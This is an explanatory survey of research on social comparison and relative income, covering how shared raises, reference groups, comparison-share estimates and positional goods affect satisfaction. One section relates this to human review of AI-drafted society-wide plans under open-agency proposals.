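# Social comparison and relative standing in predicting reactions to society-wide change

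## Why a gain for everyone differs from a gain for one person

People judge how well their lives are going partly by looking at how others live, which economists and psychologists call social comparison. The people they compare themselves with are their reference group, such as colleagues, neighbours, old classmates or sometimes a whole nation. A society-wide change alters most people's circumstances at about the same time, so the circumstances of a person and their reference group change together. Findings about individuals whose circumstances changed alone may therefore not predict how people react to a society-wide change.

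A worker earns 40,000 a year in a town where nearly everyone earns the same. If the worker gets a 50% raise to 60,000 and prices don't change, the absolute improvement, meaning the change in what the worker can buy and do, is the same whether or not everyone else in town gets the raise too. The relative improvement depends on who else gets it. Relative income, which is a person's income divided by that of their reference group, rises from 1 to 1.5 if only the worker gets the raise but stays at 1 if the whole town does.

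Suppose a researcher follows the lone worker and records a rise in satisfaction of 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (the figure is invented). The researcher cannot tell from this how much a raise for everyone would increase satisfaction, because the worker's absolute and relative income both rose by half, and either could have caused the change. The effect of a shared raise could be anywhere from the full 0.6 points, if the worker enjoys only the extra goods, to nothing, if the worker enjoys only being ahead. Following a thousand lone workers would not help, since absolute and relative income rise together for each of them. The researcher needs cases in which a person's own income and the reference group's income move separately. The worker's answers also leave out the colleagues who got no raise, some of whom may mind that their relative income has fallen.

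Comparing rich people with poor people at a single moment has the same problem, because the rich have more and also rank higher. The economist Richard Easterlin took the extreme position on the shared raise in *Will Raising the Incomes of All Increase the Happiness of All*, where he held that the material norms by which people judge their lives rise in the same proportion as a society's income, cancelling the gain entirely. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, a review of later research, O'Connor (2026) more cautiously says that social comparison alone could in theory explain the paradox. The paradox is that richer people and countries are happier at any one time, yet long-run growth in income and in happiness are not significantly related.

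There are possible explanations besides comparison, and they point to a second weakness in the evidence from lone raises, which is that a society-wide change rarely alters only incomes. O'Connor lists congestion, pollution and weakening social ties among the things that may have offset the benefits of growth, along with rising unemployment and welfare cuts in China. The economist Robert Frank suggests in *How not to buy happiness* that the expected gains failed to appear because of how people in affluent societies have generally spent the money. Prices would also change. If everyone in the town has half as much again to spend, they will bid against each other for the few houses with a view. These houses are positional goods, which means their value to the owner depends strongly on how they rank against what others have. Some side effects are beneficial, however. A town that is half as rich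 again can pay for a hospital, which no single raise would have bought. So the lone worker's 0.6 could be too low or too high.

### Getting used to a gain, and predicting it

Comparison is easy to confuse with hedonic adaptation, in which a change in feeling fades as a person gets used to new circumstances. O'Connor treats both as changes in the standard against which people judge their lives, which is typically their own past in adaptation and other people in comparison. The worker who alone gets a raise to 60,000 will get used to it, just as he would if the whole town got one, so adaptation by itself gives no reason to expect the two cases to differ. It does mean that a survey taken a month after the raise may detect pleasure that a survey five years later would miss.

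Researchers disagree about how completely people adapt, and the answer seems to depend heavily on what has changed. Easterlin (2003), in *Explaining happiness*, argued that adaptation and comparison together keep a rise in income from producing any lasting rise in happiness, but that marriage, divorce and serious disability have lasting effects. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute, is more inclined to think that people adapt almost completely to most events, and that they often adapt at least partly to physical disability. Coleman's exceptions are conditions such as depression and chronic pain, which are hard to stop noticing. On either view, a plan that raises incomes should not get the same discount for adaptation as a plan that relieves chronic pain.

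An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel in a future situation. In a short review, *Affective Forecasting* (2005), Wilson and Gilbert found that people are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but usually overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year later if a random draw put them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected a large gap on a seven-point scale, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. One cause is focalism, the tendency to focus on a future event and forget how much else will occupy us when it comes.

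Forecasts about a life one has never led can be even less accurate. Coleman describes a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people both correctly guessed that healthy people would be in a better mood, but greatly overestimated the difference. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7 and the healthy people's was 0.8. The healthy people guessed that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients, and the patients guessed that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

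None of these experiments tested a change that reached everyone at once. Focalism gives some reason to worry about that case, because a person who imagines having 60,000 is likely to picture the money and may well overlook that the neighbours would have it too.

### Judging a life and feeling good

"Happiness" in this research can mean either a life evaluation or a momentary feeling. A life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their life, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. A momentary feeling is the emotion a person has during an experience or on a given day. To measure feelings, interviewers ask whether the respondent felt, for example, enjoyment or worry during much of the previous day.

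The best-known question about life evaluation is the Cantril ladder, which the American social researcher Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s. In the version that the polling company Gallup uses around the world, the interviewer describes a ladder whose steps run from 0 to 10. Step 10 stands for the best life the respondent could have, and step 0 for the worst. The interviewer then asks which step the respondent is on at present. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the average answer, pooled over three years. Many other surveys measure life evaluation by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, again from 0 to 10.

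The choice of question affects how much comparison a survey picks up. According to Gallup, answers to the ladder question track income closely, while daily feelings are more closely tied to factors such as time spent with other people. The image of a ladder may invite people to think about who stands above and below them. Earlier work had found that ladder scores were sensitive to social comparison and to a person's place in the income distribution. To learn how people interpret the question, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words that 1,581 British adults gave in response. They found, in the words of their title, that *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*.

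*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this with a much larger sample of about 197,000 people in 22 countries and territories. It measured how strongly each question correlated with eleven other items on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The satisfaction question had the higher average correlation in every country, by between 0.03 (Israel) and 0.13 (the Philippines). The researchers expected the ladder question to correlate more strongly with the financial items, as it should if it were simply a question about money, but the satisfaction question did so in 14 of the 22 countries. Interviewers had mentioned a ladder when introducing both questions, so the study probably understates any effect of the ladder image. For the town where everyone gets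 a raise, ladder scores, satisfaction scores and daily mood therefore need separate forecasts, because comparison could affect each to a different degree.

### Reviewing a plan that an AI system drafted

These distinctions have recently become useful outside survey research. Some proposals for using advanced AI safely would have people approve or reject plans that AI systems draft, and a large enough plan would amount to a society-wide change.

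The best-known design of this kind is the open agency, which Eric Drexler proposed as an alternative to a single powerful AI agent that makes plans in private and carries them out itself. In an open agency, several AI models produce competing proposals, other systems criticise and compare them, and still others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps while independent monitors watch the results. The design defines roles, and a highly capable system could fill any of them. In Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, with AI advisers to find problems and explain trade-offs.

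David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, worked out a more detailed and more mathematical version in December 2022. It includes a review stage. The people with a stake in the decision receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and then decide by something like a weighted vote whether to go ahead. (LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page credits the idea to both men, among others.)

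Either way, the reviewer has to judge a world nobody has lived in. Davidad saw this difficulty and did not trust people to do the task unaided. He called their informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent" and suggested that people are even worse at evaluating plans.

This pattern is already common for everyday tasks. Drexler's example is travel planning, where an AI system suggests options, the traveller picks one, and the system books it. Human review of a plan for a whole society has moved more slowly and remains a proposal. In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to its successor, *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme changed course in late 2025 because AI had advanced faster than its designers expected, as Dalrymple explained in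 ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now mainly funds tools for proving that software and other systems behave as specified, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann keeps some research on how to draw out and combine the preferences of the people a specification affects.

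Comparison affects the case for such plans as well as their review. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, competitors would have less reason to fight over shares. A note adds that this assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. Keeping a half share while the total grows a thousandfold then adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 units, while moving from half to nine-tenths adds only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. But the calculation counts only absolute resources. If people cared only about their share, the growth would add nothing and only the larger share would matter. Drexler has rival powers in mind, not neighbours, and few people think that comparison is all that matters. But a reviewer who applies the argument to ordinary people is making an assumption about how much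 comparison matters to them.

### Feeling, reporting and counting

A reviewer of such a plan needs to distinguish what people will feel, what they will report, and what ought to count. These are easy to confuse because researchers usually learn what people feel from what they report, and readers of the research often want to know what ought to count.

Predicting how people will feel means predicting both their moods and how their lives will seem to them once the novelty has gone. What they report will also depend on the wording of the question and on how they use the numbers on a satisfaction scale. In Coleman's example, someone answers 7 at one time and 8 at another while feeling equally happy on both occasions. Researchers call this change in what people mean by the numbers rescaling, and Coleman doubts that it is a serious problem over time. Memory can also mislead. Coleman cites a study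 in which kidney transplant patients rated their quality of life about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale after the operation. Looking back, they remembered their earlier lives as much worse than they had said at the time, so a researcher who relied on their recollections would have overestimated the transplant's benefit.

People who agree on all the data can still disagree about what ought to count, because that is an ethical question. O'Connor finds that happiness has risen in some countries and fallen in others over the long run, with no meaningful relation to how fast their economies grew, and concludes that growth alone does not amount to social progress. That conclusion depends on a premise about what progress is, which survey data cannot establish. The World Happiness Report explicitly treats wellbeing as the ultimate good, and wealth and health as good because they help people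 to feel good. On that view, the town's shared raise is worth having only to the extent that it improves how people experience their lives. Davidad suggests testing plans against a minimum requirement, such as that everyone can still obtain at least their previous standard of living. The town's raise meets that requirement even if nobody in the town becomes more satisfied. A reviewer who agrees with the World Happiness Report about wellbeing may still doubt that displeasure at a neighbour's good fortune should count against a plan.

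## How other people's incomes affect satisfaction with one's own

How much of the lone worker's gain would survive if the whole town got the raise depends on how much weight people give to other people's incomes. Economists usually express this with a formula:

change in satisfaction = k × (change in log own income − s × change in log reference income)

The reference income is the average income of the reference group. The number k is the rise in satisfaction for each unit rise in the logarithm of a person's own income when the reference income does not change. The comparison share, s, is the fraction of that effect that disappears if the reference income rises in the same proportion. At s = 0, other people's incomes have no effect on satisfaction, and at s = 1, only relative income matters. As in Drexler's calculation, using logarithms means that equal percentage raises have equal effects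 on satisfaction.

When everyone's income rises in the same proportion, the two log changes are equal and the formula simplifies to k(1 − s) times the log rise. For the 50% raise, the log rise is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If k is 0.5 on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, a worker who is the only one to get the raise gains 0.20 points. If the whole town gets it, each worker gains 0.16 points when s is 0.22, 0.10 when s is 0.5, and nothing when s is 1. This value of k is illustrative, and the invented gain of 0.6 points in the previous section would need a k of about 1.5. Whatever k is, the fraction of the gain that disappears is s.

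If everyone in town except one worker gets the raise, the formula implies that his satisfaction falls by 0.10 points at s = 0.5, even though he can buy exactly what he could before.

Giving everyone the same amount of cash has a different effect from giving everyone the same percentage raise. Suppose the average income in town is 40,000 and everyone receives an extra 10,000. At s = 0.5, a person who earned 20,000 gains about 0.15 points, while a person who earned 80,000 gains almost nothing, because the average has risen by 25% and their own income by only 12.5%. At s = 1, the richer person would lose about 0.05 points, so the formula can predict that a plan that makes everyone richer will leave some people less satisfied.

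### The average, the people above, or rank

People may compare themselves mainly with those who have more, rather than with an average. Liu, Dalton and Mukhopadhyay conclude from earlier psychology, in *Favorite Possessions Protect Subjective Well-Being Under Income Inequality* (2023), that people usually do this. Being behind then lowers satisfaction more than being ahead raises it, so s differs from person to person. The best-paid worker in town has nobody to envy and should enjoy a raise just as much if everyone else gets it too. For the worst-paid worker, a raise brings extra goods either way, but it eases the feeling of being behind only if the others don't get it.

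A third view is that people care about rank, their place in the order of incomes. Boyce, Brown and Moore argued for this in *Money and Happiness* (2010). In British survey data, they found that income rank predicted life satisfaction, whereas absolute income and the reference group's average income had no effect of their own. If they are right, a raise that leaves the order unchanged does not increase satisfaction, and one person can move up only if someone else moves down.

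The three views can lead to different predictions about the same change. Suppose five colleagues earn 30,000, 35,000, 40,000, 45,000 and 50,000, and the top earner's pay doubles to 100,000. The average rises from 40,000 to 50,000, so the middle worker loses about 0.06 points if he compares himself with the average (again with k and s at 0.5). He also loses if he compares himself only with those above him. If he cares about rank, he loses nothing because he is still third. If the worker on 35,000 gets a raise to 41,000 instead, the average hardly moves, but the middle worker drops to fourth. A plan that greatly enriches people who are already rich therefore looks harmless if people compare themselves by rank, but harmful if they compare themselves with the average.

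How a general raise affects satisfaction also depends on whether people compare incomes by ratio or by gap. Clark and Senik (2009), in *Who Compares to Whom?*, write the comparison as a gap, own income minus reference income. If everyone in a town gets a 50% raise, a worker on 30,000 who compares himself with a neighbour on 40,000 still earns three-quarters as much, but the gap grows from 10,000 to 15,000. He has therefore fallen further behind only if he compares by gap.

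### Learning what others get

Researchers have trouble telling these versions apart with ordinary surveys, because people who earn less than average also tend to rank low and have many people above them. Experiments can separate them a little better, since the researcher decides what each person learns about other people's pay.

The largest such experiment used a website, launched by the *Sacramento Bee* in 2008, that listed the pay of all California state employees. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site, and surveyed all the employees a few days later. The e-mail raised the proportion who had used the site from about a fifth to nearly half. Most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

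The analysis covered 6,411 people. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the proportion who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of a fifth over the usual rate. Employees above the median showed no significant change. The reaction came mainly from the lowest-paid quarter of each department and followed rank more closely than the size of the pay gap.

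These averages include many people who ignored the e-mail or already knew about the site. If the e-mail affected only the people it prompted to look, its effect on them was about 3.6 times as large, though those people may care more about relative pay than most.

The result fits upward comparison and rank comparison better than comparison with an average, which should have left the better-paid pleased. It can't be used to estimate s, because nobody's pay changed. The satisfaction measure also combined three questions, one of which asked whether the respondent's wage was fair in relation to others in the department. Some of the low-paid may have been angry with their employer for treating them unfairly. That anger is different from minding that a neighbour is rich, and a raise for the whole town need not provoke it.

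*Relative Income and Happiness* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment without an employer, with 860 people in the final analysis. Each participant had an anonymous partner, and a computer randomly gave each of them either 2 or 10 points. For about half the participants, each point was worth a dollar. The others each received $6 regardless of their points. Participants rated their mood on a scale from 4 to 20 before and after they learned the result.

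Among those playing for money, participants with $2 ended up about 1 point lower in mood if their partner had $10 than if their partner also had $2. But participants with $10 were no happier when their partner had only $2. We can also use the averages to answer the question about the town, on a very small scale. Compared with when both partners got $2, participants' mood was 3.0 points higher when only they got $10 and 3.4 points higher when their partner got $10 too. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that participants enjoyed the gain less when their partner shared it. If their partner had $10, having $10 instead of $2 raised participants' mood by more, about 4.4 points, because they would otherwise have been behind. How much comparison matters therefore seems to depend on where a person starts.

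Ifcher and colleagues found that being behind in worthless points lowered mood by 0.7, an effect statistically indistinguishable from that of being behind in money. They suggest that in ordinary life people may use income as a stand-in for something they care about more, such as being a productive member of society. If so, people might stop minding differences in income once they had a better measure of what they wanted to compare.

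The experiment by Ifcher and colleagues involved a few dollars and a stranger, which is very different from comparing salaries with a neighbour, and it measured momentary feeling rather than life evaluation. An earlier laboratory experiment by McBride, which they describe, also found an effect of comparison. People who played a coin-matching game against a computer were less satisfied with a round when they learned that others had won more. But McBride asked about satisfaction with the round itself, and players may have felt that they had played badly. Ifcher's experiment involved no skill, so participants could not blame themselves for the result.

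### Whom people compare themselves with

The formula needs a reference income, and most researchers assume whose income that is instead of asking people. Clark and Senik used the European Social Survey, which asked people in paid work two questions about comparison in 2006 and 2007. They analysed the answers of about 19,000 of these people in 18 countries.

When asked whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own, 36% of respondents said colleagues, 15% friends, 6% family members and 7% others. Another 36% said they did not compare. Respondents also rated how important such comparisons were to them, from 0 ("not at all important") to 6 ("very important"). A quarter answered 0, and 28% answered 4 or more. People probably compare incomes more than these answers suggest, since few like to admit to envy. About a quarter of those who answered 0 still named a group when asked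 whom they compared with.

People in poorer households and in much of Eastern Europe considered income comparisons more important, while the self-employed considered them less important. Each extra step on the importance scale was associated with happiness about 0.09 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Clark and Senik do not conclude that comparing caused the lower happiness, because unhappy people may look at others to explain their unhappiness. People who compared themselves with colleagues were slightly happier than those who compared themselves with friends, perhaps because a colleague's raise can also give them hope of getting one.

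People mostly compare their incomes with those of people they have contact with. Those who worked longer hours compared more, particularly with colleagues, and those who often met others socially were more likely to compare with friends. Parents compared more with family. Employees of small firms, who had fewer colleagues, compared less with them. People who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays compared more overall, especially with "others", a group that may include people they have never met. Card and colleagues found a similar pattern at the University of California, where 87% of the new users they asked had looked up their own department and only about a quarter had looked up other campuses.

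The people someone has contact with change when they move house, finish a degree or start a new job, so their reference group probably changes too. Clark and Senik interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe this, but the formula shows why it would matter. Suppose a worker gets a 50% raise by moving to a firm where everyone earns 50% more than at her old one. If she now compares herself with her new colleagues, her reference income has also risen by 50%, and she gains only 0.10 points at s = 0.5, the same as if the whole town had got the raise. If she still compares herself with her old colleagues, she gains the full 0.20.

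People can go on comparing themselves with groups from their past. In a survey of 25 formerly communist countries, which Clark and Senik describe, Senik asked people to compare their standard of living with that of people they had known before 1989. Doing worse than former classmates or colleagues affected their wellbeing more than their place on the social ladder did. So a society-wide change may not cover everyone's reference group. If a town gets richer on its own, residents who compare themselves with old classmates in the capital will be more pleased than those who compare themselves only with their neighbours.

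People may also be wrong about what their reference group earns. Perez-Truglia (2019), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, notes that rich people see other rich people around them and conclude that they are middle class, and that poor people, seeing other poor people, conclude the same. Satisfaction presumably depends on what people believe their reference group earns, which is why an e-mail about a website could make some university employees less satisfied even though nobody's pay had changed.

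### Estimates of the comparison share

Perez-Truglia collected estimates from five earlier studies and put them in a common form. In each study's model, satisfaction depends on a × log own income − b × log reference income. Here a is the k used above, and s is b divided by a. Because s is a ratio, estimates of s are comparable even though the studies measured satisfaction on different scales.

The highest estimate of s comes from Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005). Luttmer matched Americans' self-reported happiness to average earnings in their area, and found that people with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. The coefficients were 0.361 for own income and 0.296 for neighbours' earnings, so s is 0.82. Ifcher and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that the effect of neighbours' incomes was at least as large as that of a person's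 own.

According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, Ferrer-i-Carbonell's *Income and Well-being* studied 16,000 German adults between 1992 and 1997 and compared each of them with a reference group of people of similar education and age in the same part of the country, east or west. Perez-Truglia gives the coefficients as 0.456 for own income and 0.226 for the reference group's, so about half of the satisfaction gained from a higher income would disappear if everyone in the reference group gained too. Results were similar for eastern and western Germans.

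Another of the five studies used happiness data from Japan. In the remaining two, from Sweden and Japan, people chose between imagined situations with more income or a better relative position, and researchers calculated s from their choices. The lower bound of 0.22 is Perez-Truglia's own and comes from Norway's online tax lists.

| Evidence | s | Gain in points if everyone gets the 50% raise (k = 0.5) |
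|---|---|---|
| Norway, online tax lists (lower bound) | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Sweden, hypothetical choices | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Japan, hypothetical choices | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Germany, Ferrer-i-Carbonell | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Japan, happiness data | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| United States, Luttmer | 0.82 | 0.04 |

Four of the six estimates lie between 0.35 and 0.53, and none implies that a shared raise would be worthless. *Individual Well-Being in a Dynamic Perspective* (2007), another study of German data, likewise reports that people's satisfaction with their income depended on their absolute income, their relative income and their own past. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hypothetical choices show what people say they want, which may not be what would satisfy them, and the happiness studies share weaknesses.

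There is also little reason to expect s to have a single true value. In experiments with 3,687 people in nine countries, Liu and colleagues asked some participants to describe a favourite possession, such as something with sentimental value. These participants then made fewer wealth comparisons, and their wellbeing depended less on how unequal they thought their society was. If a few minutes of writing can reduce comparison even briefly, s depends partly on what people are paying attention to.

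### Prices, places and helpful neighbours

The most serious doubt about Luttmer's figure is that it may reflect differences in prices. Places where people earn more are usually more expensive, so someone on 40,000 in a rich area can afford less than someone on 40,000 in a poor one. Perez-Truglia points out that happiness would then fall as neighbours' incomes rose, even if nobody compared themselves with anyone.

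Suppose that people don't compare incomes at all, so the true s is 0, and that prices are 3% higher wherever average incomes are 10% higher. A researcher who ignores prices will estimate s at about 0.3. If the true s is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.65. Ifcher and two colleagues tested the effect of prices in separate work on American neighbourhoods and regions, and found that the cost of living could account for the whole negative effect of other people's incomes. Luttmer's 0.82 is therefore probably too high as an estimate of comparison alone.

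This problem affects Ferrer-i-Carbonell's estimate less, because a graduate and a school-leaver of the same age in the same town pay the same prices. But the reference income in that study depends on a person's own education, age and region, so it is also roughly what the person could have expected to earn. Someone who earns less than that may be disappointed with their career without thinking much about other people.

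Places differ in many ways besides prices, such as crime, commuting and the quality of schools, and people choose where to live partly for these reasons. Ifcher and colleagues consider two studies the most credible on how neighbours' incomes affect happiness, because chance played a large part in who had richer neighbours in both. One followed poor American families in Moving to Opportunity, a programme that offered some of them, chosen by lottery, help moving to less poor neighbourhoods. The other followed the neighbours of winners in the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which pays out to ticket-holders in a randomly drawn postcode. Neither found that richer neighbours made people less happy.

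These results are evidence against a large s, but they don't show that s is 0. The American families also moved to different streets and schools, and the benefits of those changes may have hidden a loss of satisfaction from comparison. The Dutch neighbours knew that the money came from luck, and people may resent a lucky winner less than a colleague who has been earning more for years. People may also compare themselves with colleagues far more than with neighbours, as Clark and Senik's survey suggests.

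In some studies, people with richer neighbours are more satisfied. *So far so good*, which used German and British surveys, reports that others' incomes have the usual negative effect overall but a positive one among West Germans under 45, who may see those incomes as a sign that their own will rise. Ifcher and colleagues cite several studies that found a positive effect within people's immediate neighbourhoods, which most of the researchers attributed to local public goods such as well-kept parks. One study in South Africa suggested altruism instead, meaning that people may be glad that those around them are doing well.

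The coefficient on other people's incomes therefore measures the net effect of any displeasure at being behind, higher prices, better parks and any pleasure people take in their neighbours' success. A coefficient of zero could mean that people never compare themselves with others, or that comparison lowers their satisfaction about as much as the better parks raise it.

Ifcher and colleagues describe a study by Clark and two co-authors that separated two of these effects, using data on small neighbourhoods in Denmark. Among people with the same income, those in richer neighbourhoods were more satisfied. When their neighbourhoods were also equally rich, those who ranked higher among their neighbours were more satisfied. A shared raise would make the whole neighbourhood richer without changing anyone's rank, so on this evidence the town's workers would gain from each other's raises as well as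 their own.

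## Goods whose value depends on rank

How much people enjoy a shared raise also depends on what they spend it on. If everyone in the town earns 50% more, builders can give every family a bigger kitchen, but only one family can have the house at the top of the hill.

The British economist Fred Hirsch argued in "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", part of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that economic growth cannot satisfy desires for goods whose value depends on rank. He divided the economy in two. In the material economy, better technology keeps increasing output, so goods that only the rich can afford today may be common in a generation. In the positional economy, supply is fixed or nearly so. Coastline is limited, and a company has one chief executive however rich its staff become. As people satisfy more of their material wants, they spend more money and effort on positional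 goods, and Hirsch thought this was why growth kept disappointing people in rich countries.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, sorts Hirsch's examples by why they are scarce. Nature limits the number of beautiful landscapes, and no one can paint more Old Masters. Crowds spoil an undiscovered beach, even though each visitor came for the sea and not to outdo anyone. Status symbols differ because people want them for their scarcity, so making more of them removes their appeal.

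Robert Frank later narrowed the term "positional good" to goods whose value depends strongly on rank. A house by the sea can be positional in Hirsch's sense but not in Frank's. Suppose a machine could give every house in town a perfect sea view. An owner who likes looking at the sea would enjoy it as much as before, but an owner who likes having the best view in town would lose most of what he paid for. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's wider class "fixed-supply goods" to avoid confusing the two.

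When everyone gets richer, goods in fixed supply mostly stay with the same people. If ten houses in a town have a view, the ten richest households can outbid the rest both before and after everyone gets a 50% raise, and the price may rise by half. The higher price is not itself a waste, because the sellers gain what the buyers lose. Waste starts when people compete by working or studying more, which can happen even without envy. Hirsch observed that as more candidates for leading jobs get degrees, employers demand longer ones, and candidates spend extra years studying for the same number of jobs.

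Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, finds Hirsch's category far too broad, with college education as a leading example, and objects that Hirsch never shows why such scarcity is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. These criticisms have some force, because a longer degree may also make people better at the job, and nobody can do much about the shortage of hilltops. But people might be able to waste less effort competing for hilltops, which is the possibility that interests Frank.

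### How everyone can spend more and stay in the same place

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares the competition for rank to an arms race. A family that buys a larger house makes its neighbours' houses look smaller. Frank calls this harm to the neighbours a positional externality, and the family has no more reason to consider it than a factory owner has to consider the harm from the factory's smoke. Some neighbours respond by buying larger houses themselves. Once enough of them have done so, everyone is back at their old rank, with a bigger house and a bigger mortgage. To pay for the house, they may have worked longer hours or taken a more dangerous job for higher pay, giving up leisure and safety because people compare these less than they compare houses.

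An experiment in *Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025) used a choice that illustrates the trap. Anna and Ben each earn €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week, and their employer offers each either €4,000 more a year or five hours off a week. Suppose that each compares incomes with the other, that k and s are again 0.5, and that five hours off add 0.05 points to a person's satisfaction (an invented figure). Taking the money then raises a person's own satisfaction by 0.072 points and lowers the other's by 0.036. The table gives each person's total gain in hundredths of a point.

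| | Ben takes the time off | Ben takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna takes the time off** | Anna 5.0, Ben 5.0 | Anna 1.4, Ben 7.2 |
| **Anna takes the money** | Anna 7.2, Ben 1.4 | Anna 3.6, Ben 3.6 |

Anna gains 2.2 more by taking the money, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So both take it and gain 3.6 each, though they would have gained 5.0 each if neither had taken it. Their relative income has not changed, but both are still better off than before the offer.

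The trap exists only if five hours off are worth between 3.6 and 7.2 to each of them. If the time is worth more, both would take it without any help, and if it is worth less, taking the money is best for both. The trap also disappears if leisure is as positional as income. Suppose that Ben's time off lowers Anna's well-being by half of what her own time off is worth to her, and vice versa. If both take time off, each now gains only 2.5, so both do better by taking the money, which gives each of them 3.6. Frank makes the same point about armaments, arguing that there would be no arms race if countries minded falling behind in domestic consumption as much as falling behind in arms.

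Obst put this choice between money and time off to German university students, who chose for an imagined future relative. When half the relative's colleagues were taking the money and half the time off, so that the choice affected how the relative's income compared with theirs, 47% of the students chose the money. When the students chose for the relative and all the colleagues together, only 36% did. Frank's account predicts this drop, but a difference of 11 percentage points also means that most students' choices probably didn't depend on comparison. Obst could not rule out that some of those who switched were thinking of promotion, since an employee who works longer than colleagues looks more committed.

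Outside experiments, Frank points to American houses. The median size of a newly built house rose by about a third, from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner could afford to spend only about 15% more. The incomes of the top 1% roughly tripled. In Frank's explanation, the richest built larger houses, which changed what people just below them considered acceptable, and so on down the income scale. He calls this an expenditure cascade. It fits the figures, but cheaper mortgages might also explain them. American counties with more unequal earnings also have higher house prices and more bankruptcies, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

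### Frank's tax

Frank proposes taxing the spending people use to compete for rank, preferably through a progressive consumption tax. A household would pay tax on what it earns minus what it saves, at a rate that rises with its spending. In the example, if the tax took a third of the extra €4,000, choosing the money would bring a gain of 4.9 instead of 7.2. Anna and Ben would then each prefer the time off, so neither would pay the tax, and each would end up with 5.0 instead of 3.6.

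In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank models the tax after pollution charges and argues that positional spending does tangible harm to others as well as making them feel bad. His standard example is that where a school's quality depends on the price of nearby houses, a family that spends less on housing than others has to send its children to a worse school. Even someone who gives envy no weight can accept that this is a real loss.

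The main objection is that the tax helps only if people turn to something less positional. Kashdan and Klein, in *Assume the Positional*, doubt that leisure or government activities are much less positional than the things Frank would tax. If they are right about leisure, Anna and Ben were both right to take the money, and the tax would leave them worse off. Kashdan and Klein accept that positional goods are scarce, but think that people have found other ways to limit the waste and that Frank ignores familiar reasons for distrusting a larger government.

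Stopping a real race may not help everyone either. Anna and Ben both gain because they start out equal. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on conspicuous consumption, shows that when incomes are unequal, the spending pattern that maximizes total welfare can leave the rich worse off, because they have to make up for the harm their spending does to those below them.

### Choosing between imaginary worlds

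Researchers can ask people questions to find out whether leisure is less positional than income. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway introduced the usual method in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). Respondents choose between a world where they have more than other people and one where they have more than in the first world but less than the people around them. About half of the respondents in that study would have accepted half the real income to have more than others. Respondents cared least about being ahead in holidays.

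Frank reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. He concludes that housing is a positional good and holidays are not.

However, being ahead of others means giving up only a quarter of the house but half of the holiday. If satisfaction with houses and holidays follows the same formula as satisfaction with income, anyone with an s above 0.26 will pick the smaller house, but only someone with an s above 0.39 will pick the shorter holiday. A person with an s of 0.3 for both goods would give the same answers as Frank's majority.

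Later surveys have mostly found the same order as Frank, but with smaller differences between goods. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, found that relative position matters even for holidays and insurance, and that people also care about the absolute quality of their cars and houses. A later Swedish survey, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, found that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not.

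The largest survey to use Solnick and Hemenway's method on the general public was conducted in Germany. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people online and let them answer that they had no preference. For income, 32.8% chose being better off than others over being better off in absolute terms, compared with 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. Respondents chose the relative advantage more often for their children than for most other items. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one, and school grades were also near the top.

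A gap of 7.5 percentage points between income and leisure is a weak basis for a tax, though the real gap may be somewhat larger. Behringer and two co-authors found signs that some people chose for reasons other than rank, taking the larger income because they were short of money or less leisure because they believe in hard work.

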